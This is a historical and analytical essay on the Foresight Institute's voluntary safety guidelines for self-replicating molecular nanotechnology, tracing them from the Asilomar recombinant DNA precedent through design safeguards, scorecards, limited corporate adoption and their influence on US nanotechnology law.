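# The Foresight Institute's nanotechnology guidelines as a model for AI self-governance

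## Why nanotechnologists wrote safety rules in advance

The Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology (the Guidelines) are voluntary safety rules for a technology that did not exist when they were written. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit educational organisation in Palo Alto, California, put the first public version on the web in June 2000. The rules concern machines that would build things molecule by molecule, especially those that could copy themselves. They are modelled on the rules that biologists drew up for genetic engineering in the 1970s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later responded to a call to give up such research altogether by citing the Guidelines as an example of how to manage the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and AI.

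### Building from the molecule up

Most manufacturing works from the top down. Manufacturers cast, saw or machine a lump of material into the desired shape, and even computer chips are made in a similar way. Living things grow from the bottom up. Molecular machines inside each cell join molecules together one by one, and so many cells work at once that they can build a redwood or a human brain. The law professor Glenn Reynolds used this contrast to introduce nanotechnology to lawyers in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003).

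Molecular nanotechnology (MNT) is the proposal to build things from the bottom up with designed machines instead of evolved ones. The Foresight Institute defined it as the ability to "program matter with molecular precision" and to scale the result up to three-dimensional products of any size. The basic tool would be an assembler, a device about as big as a bacterium that picks up a molecule and sets it down in a chosen place. Chemists have far less control. They adjust the temperature, pressure and acidity, let enormous numbers of molecules react, and collect whatever results. Genetic engineers have more control, but only over substances that living cells can handle. Reynolds compared them to a clothing industry that had to train spiders and silkworms because nobody had invented the loom.

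In 2000 molecular manufacturing was still a long way off. Researchers at IBM could push single molecules around with the tip of a microscope probe, which Neil Jacobstein, chairman of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing (IMM), called a very primitive practice in a talk at Stanford that January (Jacobstein, in *Nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing*). He reported that researchers in the field, asked informally, expected molecular manufacturing in about fifteen years. Five months later the Foresight Institute told the press that full development was still decades away.

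One assembler, placing one molecule at a time, would take far too long to make anything a person could pick up. Industry would need vast numbers of them, and the obvious way to get them cheaply is to have assemblers build more assemblers. Thirty rounds of doubling turn one machine into more than a billion. Jacobstein told the Stanford audience that self-replication would lower costs and make industrial-scale manufacturing possible. A machine that can copy itself is called a replicator. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) later specified that a fully autonomous replicator must contain the equipment to build another like itself, the instructions for doing so, and the means to read them.

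Replicators are both attractive and frightening because they can keep doubling their numbers. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), which introduced the idea of assemblers to the public, K. Eric Drexler described a scenario that became famous as "gray goo," in which replicators escape and copy themselves, using the living world as raw material, until they have consumed it.

Nanotechnologists themselves may not have believed that gray goo was likely to happen by accident. James Lewis wrote in 2009 that people in the field had recognised the accidental version as a red herring by 1988 (Lewis, in *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing*). By his account, they also worked out during the 1990s that a factory full of specialised molecular machinery would be far more efficient than free-floating, general-purpose assemblers, and that nothing in it could survive on its own. The Foresight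 Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), the topics list for a members' meeting that May, includes a session under Ralph Merkle, a leading nanotechnology researcher, based on the premise that good design could effectively eliminate the accident and that weapons were the less certain problem.

So the nanotechnologists must have had reasons besides fear of an accident for writing rules so early. Drexler had written in 1986, the year the institute was founded, that society's chances would improve if "a sound set of ideas has been hammered out" before the public took notice. By 1999 there was also a more defensive motive. Jacobstein worried that governments would notice a risk and rush to regulate it without understanding it. The Foresight Institute's *Program 1999 Fall Foresight Weekend* (1999) said more bluntly that if the members did not come up with good guidelines,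 somebody else probably would, and "we can be pretty sure we won't like whatever that is". It also said the purpose was to make development safer without slowing it down. That was a legitimate aim, and it helps to explain why the biologists' experience appealed to the group so much.

### What the biologists had done

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned to object. A student of Berg's was interested in growing the hybrid in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and nobody knew what a tumour virus's genes might do there. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed that part of the work. The fullest account of what followed comes from Donald Fredrickson, who directed the US National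 Institutes of Health (NIH) when it issued its rules (Fredrickson 1991, in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

The technique soon became much easier. In 1972 a doctoral student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, which will join to any other DNA cut the same way. Within months Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used the enzyme to combine two rings of DNA, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. When Boyer described the work at a conference in June 1973, someone in the audience called out that they could now combine any DNA. The participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, and *Science* printed their letter that September. In it they warned of hybrids "with biological activity of unpredictable nature" and asked for a committee to study the problem.

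Berg chaired the committee, and in July 1974 its members published their own letter. They asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA able to copy itself in bacteria. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. Many scientists disliked the pause, but by all accounts they all observed it. Berg and Singer (1995), who report this in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, were among the organisers and may remember events favourably, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account.

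The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on California's Monterey peninsula. About 150 molecular biologists came, some sixty of them from outside the United States, and sixteen journalists watched. Working groups had graded experiments by hazard, and people whose own research was in the top grades were dismayed. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without the proposed restrictions. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained negligence and strict liability to the scientists, and one lawyer suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over their experiments. This was the scientists' equivalent of the "somebody else" in the Foresight programme. Fredrickson thinks the session hardened their resolve to finish the job themselves.

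The next morning they agreed, with four or five hands raised against, that work should resume under safeguards that varied with the risk. A day later a new NIH advisory committee adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

The full NIH rules followed in July 1976. They assigned each type of experiment a level on two scales. The physical scale ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, with airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. On the biological scale, EK1 meant a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that was unlikely to settle in the human bowel. For EK2, researchers had to use a strain so weakened that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and for EK3 they also had to check the strain's safety by feeding it to animals. The nanotechnologists later asked for a very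 similar safeguard, replicators that could not function in the wild.

The NIH rules were not law, and Congress enacted none of the controls its members proposed. But the NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA research and could withhold support from anyone who ignored the rules, so laboratories that depended on federal grants had little choice but to comply. Private companies could ignore the rules, but many followed them anyway and sent their plans to the NIH for review. Reynolds notes that standard licensing contracts came to call for this. "Self-governance", meaning rules that developers write for themselves and follow without legal compulsion, therefore fits the companies better than it fits the university scientists who started the effort.

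The NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978, as researchers learned that the organisms were far less dangerous than some had feared. By 1995 Berg and Singer could report that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, that scientists had performed millions of them, and that nobody had documented any harm to public health. Good high schools taught the technique. But town meetings, draft bills and attempts to have the courts forbid the research had followed Asilomar, and Fredrickson wrote of "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety" before scientists and the public made peace.

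### From Monterey to version 3.7

Twelve people met in Monterey from 19 to 21 February 1999, twenty-four years after Asilomar, to draft rules for MNT. The Foresight Institute and the IMM, both based in Palo Alto, sponsored the workshop. Foresight was founded in 1986 in response to Drexler's book, and the IMM in 1991 to carry out research towards MNT. The participants were James Bennett, Greg Burch, Drexler, Jacobstein, Tanya Jones, Merkle, Mark Miller, Ed Niehaus, Pat Parker, Christine Peterson, Reynolds and Philippe Van Nedervelde.

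Reynolds described the group as coming from the scientific, defence, environmental and legal communities, but Jacobstein called it a group of people from the IMM and Foresight. Peterson was Foresight's president, Jacobstein chaired the IMM, and Drexler and Merkle were the best-known names at both. Nobody at Monterey had a replicator to give up. The organisers of Asilomar, by contrast, had brought together virologists, bacterial geneticists and others who suspected one another of wanting to restrict the wrong experiments, and many of them had work under way that the outcome could stop.

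The participants wanted organisations that sponsored molecular nanotechnology research to endorse and adopt the rules, and they hoped this would inspire effective self-regulation. They also wanted to educate researchers about its risks and benefits. In the long run, they hoped the text would be useful to policy makers and the public.

The participants agreed to review the draft among themselves, discuss it at wider Foresight meetings during 1999, and then release it on the web. Jacobstein led discussions of it in May and November. Merkle attached it to testimony before Congress in June, and Jacobstein presented parts of it in the Stanford talk. But a year after Monterey, the participants had still not released it and were debating whether the Guidelines were developed enough for wide publication.

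Then, in its April 2000 issue, *Wired* published "Why the future doesn't need us" (Joy, 2000), an essay by Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In the subtitle, Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were "threatening to make humans an endangered species". He proposed relinquishment, a decision not to develop the technologies judged too dangerous. The draft Guidelines were already more than a year old, so the essay cannot have prompted them, but it very likely settled the argument about publishing them. The dangers of self-replicating machines had suddenly become a public topic, and the people who had spent a year on rules for such machines had not yet made any public.

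Robert Freitas, a specialist in medical nanotechnology, then reviewed the draft critically, and Merkle and Jacobstein revised it. Version 3.6 went before the members' meeting, titled "Confronting Singularity", in Palo Alto on 19 to 21 May 2000. The meeting's topics also included AI, for which the members had discussion questions but no draft guidelines. One session was on the risks of runaway AI, and another was on whether people who debug a human-level AI should take a Hippocratic oath. Joy was tentatively listed for the second.

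Foresight had also invited Joy to the session on the Guidelines, and he came with constructive suggestions. One was to require developers to carry insurance, so that safety would affect them financially. Jacobstein worked the comments into version 3.7, though the insurance requirement became weaker. Under the relevant principle, incentives such as insurance discounts for organisations that certify their compliance only "could be provided". Compulsory insurance remains in the background notes, in a list of possible ways to enforce future versions.

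Foresight announced the publication of its guidelines on 14 June 2000, in a press release that described them as the start of an open discussion (Foresight Institute, *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology*, 2000).

### What the authors claimed for the precedent

Version 3.7 devotes one paragraph to the NIH rules, citing them as an example of self-regulation and as evidence that "advance preparations are possible and can be effective". In support, it points out that privately funded researchers kept submitting their plans for review although they did not have to. It acknowledges that the NIH progressively relaxed the rules, but maintains that they achieved their intended effect.

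They also conceded that the machines they had in mind would be very different from the organisms the NIH regulated, "just as a 747 is very different from a sparrow, even though both fly". This is fair as a point about engineering, and it even helps their case, because bacteria evolve and swap genes on their own, while a designer could in principle leave those abilities out of a machine.

The comparison with Asilomar is weaker on timing. The biologists acted before any harm had occurred, but after the technology existed. Boyer and Cohen's hybrid DNA was already growing in *E. coli* when the biologists wrote their first letter, and the 1974 pause stopped experiments that people were ready to do. Lewis, who was associated with Foresight, wrote nine years after version 3.7 of the guidelines that Asilomar dealt with an existing technology, whereas self-replicating nanotechnology was a proposal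 that most scientists still doubted. Lewis added that none of the work needed over the following decade was held up by a lack of rules for keeping replicators from escaping.

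## The design rules for machines that copy themselves

The central rule of the Guidelines is that "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." It is the first development principle in the Foresight Institute's version 3.7, and the drafters worded it more firmly than the principles around it. For example, they only discouraged evolution, and wrote that replicating systems "should" generate audit trails.

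The rule allows replicators but limits what they can do, wherever they are kept. It prohibits a machine that could feed on seawater, even if it is locked in a vault, and allows one that can copy itself only in a tank of special chemicals, even if it is dropped in the sea. The nanotechnologists put most of their effort into designing replicators that couldn't copy themselves outside controlled conditions, much like the NIH's weakened bacteria, and much less into physical barriers such as airlocks.

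Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and entrepreneur who commented on a later draft, drew the Guidelines as a flowchart. She first asks whether a device replicates itself. If it does not, it passes as long as it is ecologically healthy, including for workers and the public, and does not threaten national security. If it does replicate, she asks whether it does so in a controlled environment. Most of the technical safeguards are meant to prevent replication anywhere else.

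### How fast a replicator multiplies

The drafters had reason to be strict, because a population that keeps doubling can become enormous before anybody sees it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints an estimate from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. Drexler imagined a replicator with several arms, a reader for its instruction tape, chemical processors and a simple computer. He put the total at under 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms a second, roughly what a fast enzyme can process, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as long as bacteria take in good conditions.

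A machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds makes 36 copies in ten hours. Each copy also makes copies, so the population doubles each time and reaches 2³⁶, or 68,719,476,736, by the end.

Sixty-eight billion machines of a billion carbon atoms each would weigh only about 1.4 milligrams. If they did not run out of materials, their total weight would pass a ton about eight hours later. Anyone who waited to see the replicators before acting would have very little time left, so the safeguards need to be built into the machines from the start.

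### Withholding materials and instructions

In a vitamin architecture, the replicator needs a part or substance that it can neither make nor find in nature. Somebody has to supply it, and copying stops when the supply runs out. Suppose each new copy of Drexler's replicator needs one vitamin molecule and the tank holds 1,000. After nine doublings there are 512 machines, and 511 vitamins have been used. In the tenth round only 489 machines can finish a copy. The population reaches 1,001 two hours and 47 minutes after the start and stays there, instead of growing to 68 billion.

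Each copy uses one vitamin, so the supply limits the number of copies no matter how quickly the machines work. A million vitamins would last twenty doublings, or about five and a half hours.

Freitas and Merkle describe engineered gut bacteria that work on a similar principle. Their designers removed the gene for making thymidine, a building block of DNA, so the bacteria survive in the gut, where thymidine is available, and die within 72 hours outside it. But thymidine occurs naturally, so the bacteria could presumably live anywhere else that had enough of it. The Guidelines go further and call for "absolute dependence" on a single artificial fuel, or on vitamins that don't exist in any natural environment.

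A machine that escaped by accident would then run out of the vitamin and stop copying itself. But someone who knew how to make the vitamin could keep the machine supplied, and a good enough engineer could redesign it to work without the vitamin. The safeguard might also weaken if industry used so much of the vitamin that it began to appear in rivers and soil.

The broadcast architecture, which Drexler sketched in his technical book *Nanosystems* and Merkle developed, instead keeps the instructions out of the machines that copy themselves. Drexler's 1986 replicator carried its whole blueprint on a tape, much as living cells carry theirs in DNA. In a broadcast system, one central computer holds the plans and sends commands to many constructors, which carry out each command without storing it. The signal can be as simple as changes in pressure. Freitas and Merkle explain that the commands guide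 a constructor step by step to assemble a second one. Both then respond to the same broadcast, and after enough rounds the operator changes the commands and has the whole population make something useful.

A constructor that drifts out of range can't build anything, because it has the equipment but no commands. The design also allows the constructors to be smaller and simpler, and the operator can switch them quickly to a new product. Freitas and Merkle chose this design for their proposed assembler, and they note that cells already use something like it. Messenger molecules carry instructions from the DNA in the nucleus to as many as ten million ribosomes, which build the specified proteins.

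Cells also show how the scheme can fail. A virus has no ribosomes, so it multiplies by feeding its own messages to the cell's. Anyone who could imitate or seize the transmitter could feed their own instructions to a population of constructors in the same way, so the version of the design that Jacobstein recommended in 2006 uses encrypted broadcasts. The physicist Freeman Dyson found encryption against hijacking the most interesting idea in the Guidelines. Freitas and Merkle quote him wondering whether cells had evolved to encrypt their vital genes to keep viruses from taking over. But encryption doesn't help if the person operating the transmitter misuses it, or if someone fits a constructor with a memory and a copy of the plans.

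### Keeping the copies identical

A copying error could remove a machine's vitamin requirement by letting it use some natural substance instead. That machine would go on reproducing without the vitamin, while all the others stopped. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in much the same way.

Natural selection requires replicators that multiply, pass on their features and vary. Freitas and Merkle take these three conditions from the biologist John Maynard Smith, and recommend designing replicators that don't vary. Version 3.7 does this mainly through encryption. Any replicator that carries enough information to describe its own manufacture should encrypt it, so that a copying error "will randomize its blueprint". The idea was at least nine years old by then. Tom Schneider (1991), in *Re: Hardware Error Checking*, a post to an online nanotechnology newsgroup, quoted another reader who credited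 Merkle with it. Schneider called it "an elegant solution", but warned that radiation and heat would always cause some errors.

In an unencrypted blueprint, one wrong symbol changes one instruction, so an arm might come out an atom too long. Most such changes do harm or nothing, but they leave the rest of the machine intact, and occasionally one is an improvement. If the blueprint is encrypted with a good cipher, every bit of a decoded block depends on every bit of the encrypted block. A copying error that flips one encrypted bit in a block of 128 makes about 64 of the decoded bits wrong, in no useful pattern. The chance of hitting any one particular improvement is about 1 in 2¹²⁸, or 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. The decoded instructions are gibberish, and the machine almost certainly builds nothing that works. Copying errors still happen, but they no longer produce the small, survivable changes that evolution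 depends on.

None of this stops someone who has the key. The machine has to decode the blueprint to build from it, so the key must be in the machine or in something it receives. Someone with the key can decode the blueprint, delete the vitamin requirement, encrypt the new version and load it. The encryption then protects the dangerous design from copying errors, just as it protected the safe one.

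A checksum is a simpler test with the same purpose. The machine calculates a number from its blueprint, and if the number is wrong, construction halts or the machine destroys itself. Merkle also advised in 1989 against giving replicators anything like sex, since organisms that exchange genes evolve more readily. Drexler doubted that machines would evolve well, because mechanical designs are brittle. Freitas and Merkle report that he thought building a replicator able to evolve would be "a distinct and challenging goal".

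These defences do not cover defects that machines can inherit without any change to the blueprint. Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, pointed out that a construction error in a robot arm might make the arms it builds more likely to have the same error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, compared this to prions, misfolded proteins that spread their shape without any change in DNA. No cipher or checksum would catch such a fault, since the blueprint stays correct. Even if it arose only once in a billion copies, ten hours of unchecked doubling would produce it about 68 times. Freitas and Merkle quote both men and include Yudkowsky's suggestion to audit a design in advance against its most likely mutations.

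The guidelines became stricter about evolution over time. In 2000 they only discouraged mutation outside sealed laboratories. By version 4, in 2004, any replicators that existed were to be "incapable of evolutionary change".

### Control paths, termination dates and audit trails

The guidelines describe each of the remaining safeguards in no more than a phrase or two. Designers could route control signals through the whole device so that no part works on its own. An arm that broke off, or that a thief removed, would then do nothing. This would make it harder to build a rogue machine from pieces of safe ones, though someone who could build a new controller might still manage it.

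A termination date makes a machine stop at a set time, but its effectiveness depends on details that the drafters left open. If each copy gets a lifetime of ten hours from its own completion, the population never dies out, because every machine has time to reproduce 36 times first. The whole family therefore needs the same date, and it has to be early. A shared limit of ten hours still allows 68 billion machines, while a limit of two hours allows 128. A faulty clock would defeat the limit, as would anyone able to edit the program.

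Audit trails record what a system has copied, so that investigators can trace an escaped or stolen replicator to its source. They can't prevent the escape or theft by themselves. A developer who expects to be traced will probably take more care, but one who means harm will leave the records out.

### From safer replicators to none

By 2004 the nanotechnologists had a simpler answer, which was to do without replicators. Phoenix and Drexler made the case that year in "Safe exponential manufacturing". Drexler (2004) summarised it in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, saying that systems that do not replicate themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture with molecules. The alternative is a kind of factory that, by Lewis's account, people in the field had come to favour in the 1990s. Some of its machines put molecules together into tiny blocks, and others join the blocks into larger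 and larger parts until the product is big enough to use. Output can still grow exponentially, because people can use the tools in one factory to make tools for the next. But no machine in the factory holds both the equipment and the plans for making another like itself.

Such a factory is very different from gray goo. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix helped to found, listed five abilities that a runaway replicator would have to combine in one small package: moving about, shielding itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light, carrying a complete blueprint with computers to interpret it, breaking down whatever chemicals it met into feedstock, and building new machines from the feedstock. The tools in a factory have only the last ability, and only while they are plugged in. Freitas and Merkle, who reproduce the list, agree that molecular manufacturing does not require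 self-replication.

The Foresight Institute adopted this position in version 4, which Jacobstein wrote as a set of self-assessment scorecards. Designers of manufacturing systems were to use no self-replicating machines, and everyone was to avoid them except in "approved and controlled circumstances". For any replicators that people built anyway, version 4 combined the older vitamin and broadcast safeguards into one more general rule. Each replicator was to have an absolute requirement for some information, material, component or energy that was available only where people deliberately supplied it.

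This was a considerable change from four years earlier, when Jacobstein had presented self-replication as the way to make molecular manufacturing cheap. If Phoenix and Drexler were right, developers would lose nothing by giving up self-replication, which is a strong point in favor of a voluntary rule. But nobody had built either kind of system, so the claim about efficiency rested on analysis of designs.

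In version 6, in 2006, Jacobstein again left a little room for replicators by separating autonomous ones from non-autonomous ones. An autonomous replicator carries its own equipment and instructions, while a non-autonomous one depends on an outside source for something essential. The clearest example of a non-autonomous replicator is a constructor in a broadcast system. Jacobstein wanted manufacturing to use no autonomous replicators, but he thought non-autonomous systems, under many layers of control, might be useful in medicine, environmental monitoring and security. Freitas and Merkle were stricter about medicine. They argued that devices used inside the body should not copy themselves, since a factory can make them beforehand and they will be smaller and simpler as a result.

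The distinction is less clear for the vitamin architecture. A machine that carries its whole blueprint and lacks only one artificial substance seems to fit the definition of an autonomous replicator, which covers machinery and instructions but not materials. Yet Jacobstein counted this architecture among the "inherently safe" designs.

### Accidents and adversaries

Jacobstein also argued that developers could make replicators "arbitrarily safe" by layering redundant controls. He pointed to 137 design properties that Freitas and Merkle had catalogued, which range from the number of vitamin parts a replicator needs to whether its offspring are fertile. Each is a possible point at which to identify, restrict or deactivate the machine. This is a good argument about accidents, because if two safeguards each fail once in a million times, and nothing causes them to fail together, both will fail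 once in a trillion times.

This argument is much weaker when applied to people, because someone who wants a dangerous replicator can remove every safeguard at once or never include them. Jacobstein conceded in version 6 that most guidelines and embedded controls "can be circumvented by a sophisticated and determined adversary". He thought terrorists could, with considerable difficulty, engineer a replicator that would spread in the natural environment. He proposed monitoring and a defensive "immune system" of other machines to counter this threat.

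The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology saw almost no military or commercial value in gray goo, but it worried that blackmailers might try to build it, as might hobbyists like those who release computer viruses. Phoenix and Drexler expected more trouble from weapons, which would be easier to build than runaway replicators and more likely to attract money.

Version 3.7 of the guidelines argues against a ban on the grounds that even one that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who evaded it. The same objection applies to voluntary design rules, probably with more force, since a single replicator without safeguards could become 68 billion in ten hours. The best reply is that a ban would also stop responsible groups from developing defences, as Freitas and Merkle argued, while design rules would not. Even so, several of the nanotechnologists wanted some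 prohibitions. Freitas called in 2000 for an immediate international moratorium on building non-biological replicators that forage for themselves, and Phoenix and Drexler wrote in 2004 that society "can and should" prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine.

Dyson, by contrast, thought the Guidelines might be "a bit too cautious", although he had warned in a 1972 lecture that self-reproducing machines, used unwisely, offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster". Rothblatt proposed loosening the central rule by creating an international body, IntelRep, that could allow replication in open systems. Its member states would screen customers and prosecute anyone who replicated without permission.

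Dyson was not very worried that the rules were too cautious, because people could relax them as they gained experience, as they had with recombinant DNA. But the experience with recombinant DNA came from laboratories that already had the organisms, and developers who followed version 4 would rarely build a replicator to learn from.

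## How compliance was meant to work and what happened

The Guidelines had no legal force, and the Foresight Institute had no grants or technology to withhold from a developer who ignored them. The drafters relied on professional norms, backed by incentives that other people would have to provide: cheaper insurance, access to advanced technology, and a commercial penalty for refusing to comply.

### Why a developer would have signed

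The norms came first. People in the field were to develop professional guidelines, use them, and act when they noticed unsafe practices.

Insurers would give a discount to organisations that certified their compliance. This is sensible in general, since insurers pay for accidents and so want to know which precautions prevent them. But they normally calculate premiums from past losses, and replicators had never caused any.

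Access was probably the stronger incentive. In version 3.7, which Freitas and Merkle reprint, willingness to self-regulate was to be one condition for using advanced forms of MNT. Developers were to pass on manufacturing capability, "whenever possible", only to responsible people who had agreed to use the Guidelines. This restriction did not apply to products that satisfied the Guidelines, so anyone could buy a medical device made with MNT. Version 4, the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* of 2004, also required users of advanced forms to allow outside inspections, with protection for trade secrets.

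Governments, companies and individuals who refused to comply were to suffer a "competitive disadvantage". According to Version 4, this meant they would find it harder to get research funding, designs, software, hardware and business partners.

Restricting access and penalising refusal both depend on who develops the technology first. If the leading developers have all signed, they can refuse to deal with anyone who hasn't, which gives latecomers a strong reason to join. But a company or government that builds the first assembler without having signed doesn't need anyone else's designs. The drafters also warned that overly strict treaties could put "rule-following nations" at a competitive disadvantage, the same penalty they proposed for people who broke the rules.

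Version 4 puts all of these incentives in a list of guidelines for governments, so the self-governance code had come to depend on governments to make it work.

### Scorecards without a scorekeeper

Jacobstein turned the Guidelines into three scorecards, for professionals, industry and governments, because self-assessment was becoming a standard part of quality programmes in industry and government. Users scored themselves on each item from 0 (no compliance) to 5 (high compliance). The professional and industry scorecards each had eight items and a maximum score of 40, and the government scorecard had eleven items and a maximum of 55. Professionals scored themselves on items such as planning for a product's whole life cycle, companies on items such as encryption and audit trails, and governments on items such as whether they regulated different kinds of nanotechnology differently.

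An outsider could have learned very little from the totals. A company that gave itself 5 on seven of the eight industry items and 0 on the one that requires replicators to be incapable of evolving would score 35. A company that gave itself 4 on every item would score 32 and look worse. No company had replicators in 2004, so any company could have given itself full marks on the four items that only restrict replicators, which are worth 20 of the 40 points.

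Nobody checked the scores. Version 4 of the guidelines names no one to receive them and sets no passing mark, and the Foresight Institute thought precise scoring unnecessary at that stage. Rothblatt complained in a July 2005 lecture that people who scored themselves had no way of knowing what to do with the result.

The drafters saw this as a beginning. They wrote that the Guidelines would eventually have to become specific enough to support a legally enforceable framework. Their list of ways to enforce the Guidelines, which in 2006 still applied only to future versions, included laboratory certification, random inspections and "stiff legal and economic penalties". They expected enforcement to be imperfect, but thought that unpredictable inspections and swift consequences might still deter people.

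### One company signs

Zyvex, a company that wanted to build assemblers, became the first corporate supporter of the Guidelines in the June 2000 press release that announced them. Its support is weak evidence of how outsiders saw the rules, because Merkle and Freitas, who had helped to draft them, were senior scientists at the company.

James Von Ehr, who ran Zyvex, expected professional ethics to lead other developers to adopt the Guidelines. He also proposed that grant-making agencies, "even military ones", require a pledge of adherence before funding advanced nanotechnology. The NIH had enforced its own rules in much the same way, and the requirement would have given the Guidelines the force they lacked. No agency seems to have taken up the idea.

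Freitas and Merkle named no second corporate supporter in 2004. Two years later, Jacobstein included a detailed history in version 6 of the Guidelines. He listed the meetings where he had presented them and the people who had commented, but no organisation that had adopted them or insurer that had offered a discount, though he would surely have mentioned any. He wrote that explicit discussion of long-term risks and potential regulation "made acceptance difficult". A few lines later he wrote "We believe that this has happened" about the drafters' long-term hope of being useful to policy makers and the public.

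Both statements can be true, since people can learn from a code without adopting it. The nanotechnology companies of 2006 had an understandable reason to hold back. They sold things like purified nanotubes, and signing a code about replicators would have linked their products to gray goo without making them any safer. The rules were also strict. Freitas and Merkle thought them considerably more restrictive than the bioethics principles that companies engineering biological replicators subscribed to.

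Jacobstein planned to post version 6 in final form after a review period. The copy in Foresight's archive is still headed "Draft Version 6", and no later version seems to have followed.

### What Congress took from the Guidelines

The best evidence that the Guidelines informed the debate comes from the US Congress. In April 2003 Peterson and Kurzweil, who sat on Zyvex's board, testified before the House Science Committee, and they later advised on amendments to a bill to fund nanotechnology research. According to Freitas and Merkle, the Guidelines helped supply the wording of one amendment. The bill the House passed that May called for a study of whether safe nanotechnology needed "standards, guidelines, or strategies". The study was to cover seven subjects, including self-replicating machines, encryption and the distribution of molecular manufacturing.

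Freitas and Merkle complained, mistakenly, that the final Act dropped all this and kept only a study of molecular self-assembly, the tendency of some molecules to arrange themselves into structures. Congress ordered both studies, in sections 5(b) and 5(c) of Public Law 108-153, as the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* shows. Section 5(c) covers self-replicating machines, their release into natural environments, encryption, defensive technologies, the enhancement of human intelligence, and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI.

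The law omits only one of the House's seven subjects, the distribution of molecular manufacturing, which the Guidelines' rule on access covered. Congress therefore kept the technical concerns but left out the main incentive. Even so, a voluntary code with one known corporate supporter had helped put its questions into federal law.

### What the National Research Council answered

The answers came in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the whole federal nanotechnology programme. Reynolds had worried that the question about self-assembly was trivial, because researchers had already demonstrated self-assembling devices. The review committee avoided this problem by adding the broader question of whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision.

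It found that self-assembly works for materials and simple devices but fails for very complex ones, because simple self-assembly has no way to correct errors. If each part has a one-in-a-million chance of being placed wrongly, a device with 1,000 parts will come out right 99.9 per cent of the time, but one with ten million parts only about once in 22,000 attempts.

Machines that put each molecule in place might do better. The committee accepted that Drexler's arguments for such machines used established science, but many of the key concepts remained undemonstrated, and building the structures would take "tools that do not yet exist". It concluded that the speeds, error rates and efficiencies such systems could reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and advised funding experiments. The committee compared this kind of work with Konstantin Tsiolkovski's 1903 paper on space rockets,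 which engineers later vindicated, and with studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

The committee addressed rules in its chapter on responsible development, which recommends more research into how nanomaterials affect health and the environment, with some precautions in the meantime. The chapter doesn't discuss replicators, encryption or AI, although section 5(c) names all three. The committee probably didn't omit them for lack of information. Jacobstein had discussed revised versions of the Guidelines at a National Academy of Sciences workshop in February 2005, apparently the one the committee convened that month.

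### From replicators to particles

Nanomaterials were easier to study for safety because they already existed and workers could inhale them. The National Research Council cites two studies from 2004 in which researchers put carbon nanotubes into the lungs of mice and rats. Both found toxic effects unlike those of ordinary carbon black. Toxicologists also had an obvious gap to fill, because papers on natural and accidental ultrafine particles outnumbered those on engineered nanomaterials by about 100 to 1.

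The Foresight Institute moved in the same direction. In version 4 it called for toxicology of nanomaterials as "an early priority", and in July 2005 it joined the US group advising an international standards committee. According to *Foresight’s Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*, the committee's working groups deal with terminology, measurement, health and safety, and materials.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a legal reason to want more data. American law classifies a chemical as new or old by its molecular identity, so a nanoscale version of an old chemical might escape review even if it behaved quite differently. In June 2005 the agency held a public meeting on a proposal to ask companies to volunteer information.

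The result was the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, which the EPA launched in January 2008. In its interim report a year later, the agency said that 29 companies and associations had sent in information on 123 materials. It estimated that about 90 per cent of the nanoscale materials likely to be on the market had gone unreported. Only four companies had agreed to the more demanding part of the programme, which involved developing new data.

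This result is discouraging for voluntary schemes because the EPA asked for far less than the Guidelines did, asked about products that companies were already making, and had legal powers in reserve. In a 2005 study that the National Research Council describes, people in Cleveland, Dallas and Spokane had already told researchers that voluntary safety standards for industry would not be enough.

### What the biologists had

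The Guidelines expected more from voluntary rules because the NIH rules had worked. But the biologists had working experiments, so they could test their precautions and relax the rules as they learned more. Foresight had only arguments and calculations when it revised the Guidelines.

Because the work was already under way, biologists could also agree to stop it. Scientists who observe a pause give something up, which shows their colleagues that they are serious. Zyvex had no replicator in 2000, so it gave up nothing by endorsing the Guidelines. Its support may have been sincere, but we can't infer from it what the company would have done with a profitable design that broke the rules.

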